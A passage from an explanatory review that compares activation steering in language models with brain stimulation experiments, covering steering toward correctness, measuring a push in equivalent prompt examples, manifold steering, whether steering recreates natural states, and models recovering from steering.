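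Nwadike and colleagues steered with probe weights, mean differences and vectors optimized to make correct answers more likely, but none consistently helped. In one comparison across 256 problems, the optimized vectors corrected five wrong answers and made three correct ones wrong, while probe vectors applied to all 22 attention heads corrected three and made seven wrong. Because even the optimized vectors did not consistently help, it is less likely that steering failed because the researchers chose the wrong direction.

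Two of these three studies tried to steer toward correctness, which is a strange target because a signal that an answer is probably right need not contain any information about what the right answer is. Pushing a monkey's MT activity toward rightward motion supplies evidence for a particular choice, but making a model's hidden state more like that of a successful attempt doesn't supply information about which two numbers to multiply. We should therefore expect steering toward correctness to fail even if steering works well for other concepts.

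### Measuring a push in examples

Steering toward a definite behavior can be very predictable. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it agreed with various statements and measured how often its answers matched a given persona, such as a narcissist. They could make such answers more likely by steering, or by placing examples of them in the prompt. Their model of the combined effect is

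log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples, and b reflects the model's initial tendency. The constants a and γ set how much steering and examples count, and α makes each further example count for less.

This lets us measure a push by the number of examples it replaces, which is the counterpart of the equivalent stimulus. Suppose a = γ = 1, b = −4 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach a 50% chance of giving the persona's answer. A push of m = 1 lowers that number to 9, so it replaces seven examples. Increasing the push to m = 2 lowers it to 4, replacing five more.

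Bigelow and colleagues fitted the constants to some steering strengths and predicted behavior at others, with an average correlation of 0.98 between predicted and measured probabilities. As steering strength increased, the share of matching answers followed an S-shaped curve, like a monkey's choices as motion gets stronger. However, the relation did not hold at large strengths, steering typically worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct.

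An S-shaped curve also implies that a push should have the most effect when the model is undecided. Sadeghi and Becker found something similar when they steered their three models toward "unknown" on factual questions. They compared questions where the models rarely repeated their wrong answer across five further attempts with questions where the models nearly always repeated it. Steering raised the share of questions the models declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points in the first group and by 2 to 5 points in the second. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 1 to 9 points in the first group. Steering rarely turned wrong answers into correct ones, even when the model had given the correct answer on another attempt.

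### Staying within natural activations

Steering a hidden state along a straight line can produce states that ordinary text never would. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied this with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average hidden states for the seven possible answers form a loop in the order of the week.

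If the days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the center. The hidden state at that midpoint is not much closer to one day than to another. Moving from Monday to Thursday along the circle instead passes through Tuesday and Wednesday and stays in the region of natural states.

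Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the real averages and compared steering along it with steering along a straight line. Along the curve, the model's answers shifted from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in order. Along the straight line, the answers jumped between non-adjacent days, and in some cases unrelated words became more likely than any single answer. The researchers also measured how far the model's output probabilities were from those it produces without intervention. Across tasks with weekdays, months, letters and ages, this distance was about 2.8 times as large along the straight line as along the curve.

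They also searched for hidden states that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The resulting paths followed the curve much better than a straight line did, although the search had not used the curve. This is good evidence that the curved arrangement matters to the output, and it supports Jazayeri and Afraz's emphasis on perturbations that stay on the manifold.

Straight steering can still be appropriate despite this result, because the straight and curved routes both begin and end at natural states and the choice mainly affects the points in between. A curve is also more useful for a concept with many ordered values than for one with only two alternatives, which is the kind most of the brain experiments used.

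### What a successful push proves

Steering can make a model give the intended answer without recreating the state that normally leads to it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) began with a task that could show whether steering had recreated that state. A language model was trained to follow a series of moves and write down its current state after each one. The state included one bit that depended on the order of the moves.

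The researchers then flipped this bit in the hidden state and left the written text unchanged. If the model used the flipped bit, its next answer should be the result of applying the next move to the edited state. This happened 80 percent of the time in one version of the task and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent for edits in random directions. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the answer changed to match. The edit therefore changed a value that the model computed with, rather than simply favoring one answer.

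Animal experiments rarely include such a test. Gauld and colleagues came fairly close by applying the same stimulation to two groups of mice that followed opposite response rules.

Shih and colleagues next tried function vectors, a common type of steering vector made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads. In the first version of the state-tracking task, one of these vectors produced the intended next state 64 percent of the time. The resulting behavior was similar to that produced by the successful edit, even though the two directions were about 75 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.25).

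They looked at this more closely in two word tasks. A Qwen model changed verbs to the past tense, and a Llama model translated English into Spanish. The prompts contained examples with shuffled answers, and they tried to restore the behavior that correct examples would have produced. The table gives the gain in the model's preference for the right answer, scaled so that 1 is the gain from replacing the last token's hidden state with the one from a prompt with correct examples, at the chosen layer and every later layer.

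| Intervention at the chosen layer only | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At full strength, the steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They worked well, but inserting the model's normal hidden state at that layer did almost nothing, so the vectors did not work by recreating that state.

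The control directions gave different results in the two models. In Llama, four other vectors of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085, so the direction clearly mattered. In Qwen, three vectors built from other prompts or for another task had effects of 0.612 to 0.665, larger than the intended vector's effect, and a random direction had an effect of 0.175. Testing only the intended vector in Qwen would have made it seem much more specific than it was.

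Successful steering is therefore good evidence that later layers respond to the added activity, but weak evidence about how the model normally does the task. Electrical stimulation of the brain raises the same problem, although the behavioral controls in MT experiments make it more plausible that stimulation there produces a normal motion signal.

The failure of the single-layer replacement also affects how to interpret null results. Later layers can still draw on the shuffled examples earlier in the prompt, which may undo a change made at one token and one layer. Walsh and Barkett's intervention was similarly local. Their largest push was 150, close to the average difference of 137 units along their direction between settled and paper outcomes on the wager prompts, if both numbers use the same scale. A local push of roughly natural size can fail even when the model uses the information,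 so their result is only weak evidence that the direction is inert.

### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

Researchers can read every unit in an artificial network, whereas even the best recordings miss most of the neurons in a brain area. They can also change the network's activations exactly as intended, while carefully calibrated holographic stimulation still only approximates the intended pattern. Both advantages require access to the model's internals, which companies generally don't provide for models they offer only as an online service.

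Researchers can also run the same input with and without steering. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a steering experiment in which the model always chose the most probable next token, so only steering could change the output. A run with the steering strength set to zero checked for differences caused by the software. A mouse is never in exactly the same state twice, so experimenters have to compare averages over many trials.

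In the brain, much of the within-class covariance is noise that varies between presentations of the same stimulus. A network gives the same hidden state every time it reads the same text, apart from tiny numerical differences, so a probe's within-class covariance comes from differences among texts. Choice probability for a fixed input therefore has no direct counterpart in a network unless researchers add randomness. Probes can still mislead in much the same way as neural decoders, because properties of texts are correlated. For example, a probe for settled losses may partly detect the wording that tends to accompany them.

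Brains also change in response to an experiment, as when monkeys came to rely less on suppressed MT neurons. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during steering, so researchers can test thousands of pushes without one affecting the next. A failure to steer therefore cannot result from learning in earlier trials.

Later layers can nevertheless compensate for an intervention within a single run. Rushing and Nanda switched off attention heads and found that later parts of the network partly made up for the loss, to a degree that varied with the input. Hu and colleagues cite this work and compare it with the songbird experiments. In both systems, an intervention measures the combined effect of the targeted part and everything that responds to its loss.

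A model's recovery from steering can also be visible in the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them toward something unrelated. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began answering a question about probability by discussing body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation, even though the steering stayed on throughout.

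This kind of explicit and successful restart occurred in 3.8 percent of the steered answers from Llama-3.3-70B and in less than 1 percent of those from four smaller models. There were no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers. McKenzie and colleagues compare the behavior to animals redirecting their attention after a distraction, but most of it does not require the model to detect the steering itself. When they gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted more often than the steered one, so the off-topic text alone was enough to trigger a correction.

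It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. The researchers scored the relevance of the text it wrote while steering continued. The average score was 8.7 when the model started from nothing, 30.4 when it continued from an equally long passage of relevant text, and 54.5 after its own correction. Recent relevant text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from later layers counteracting the steering.
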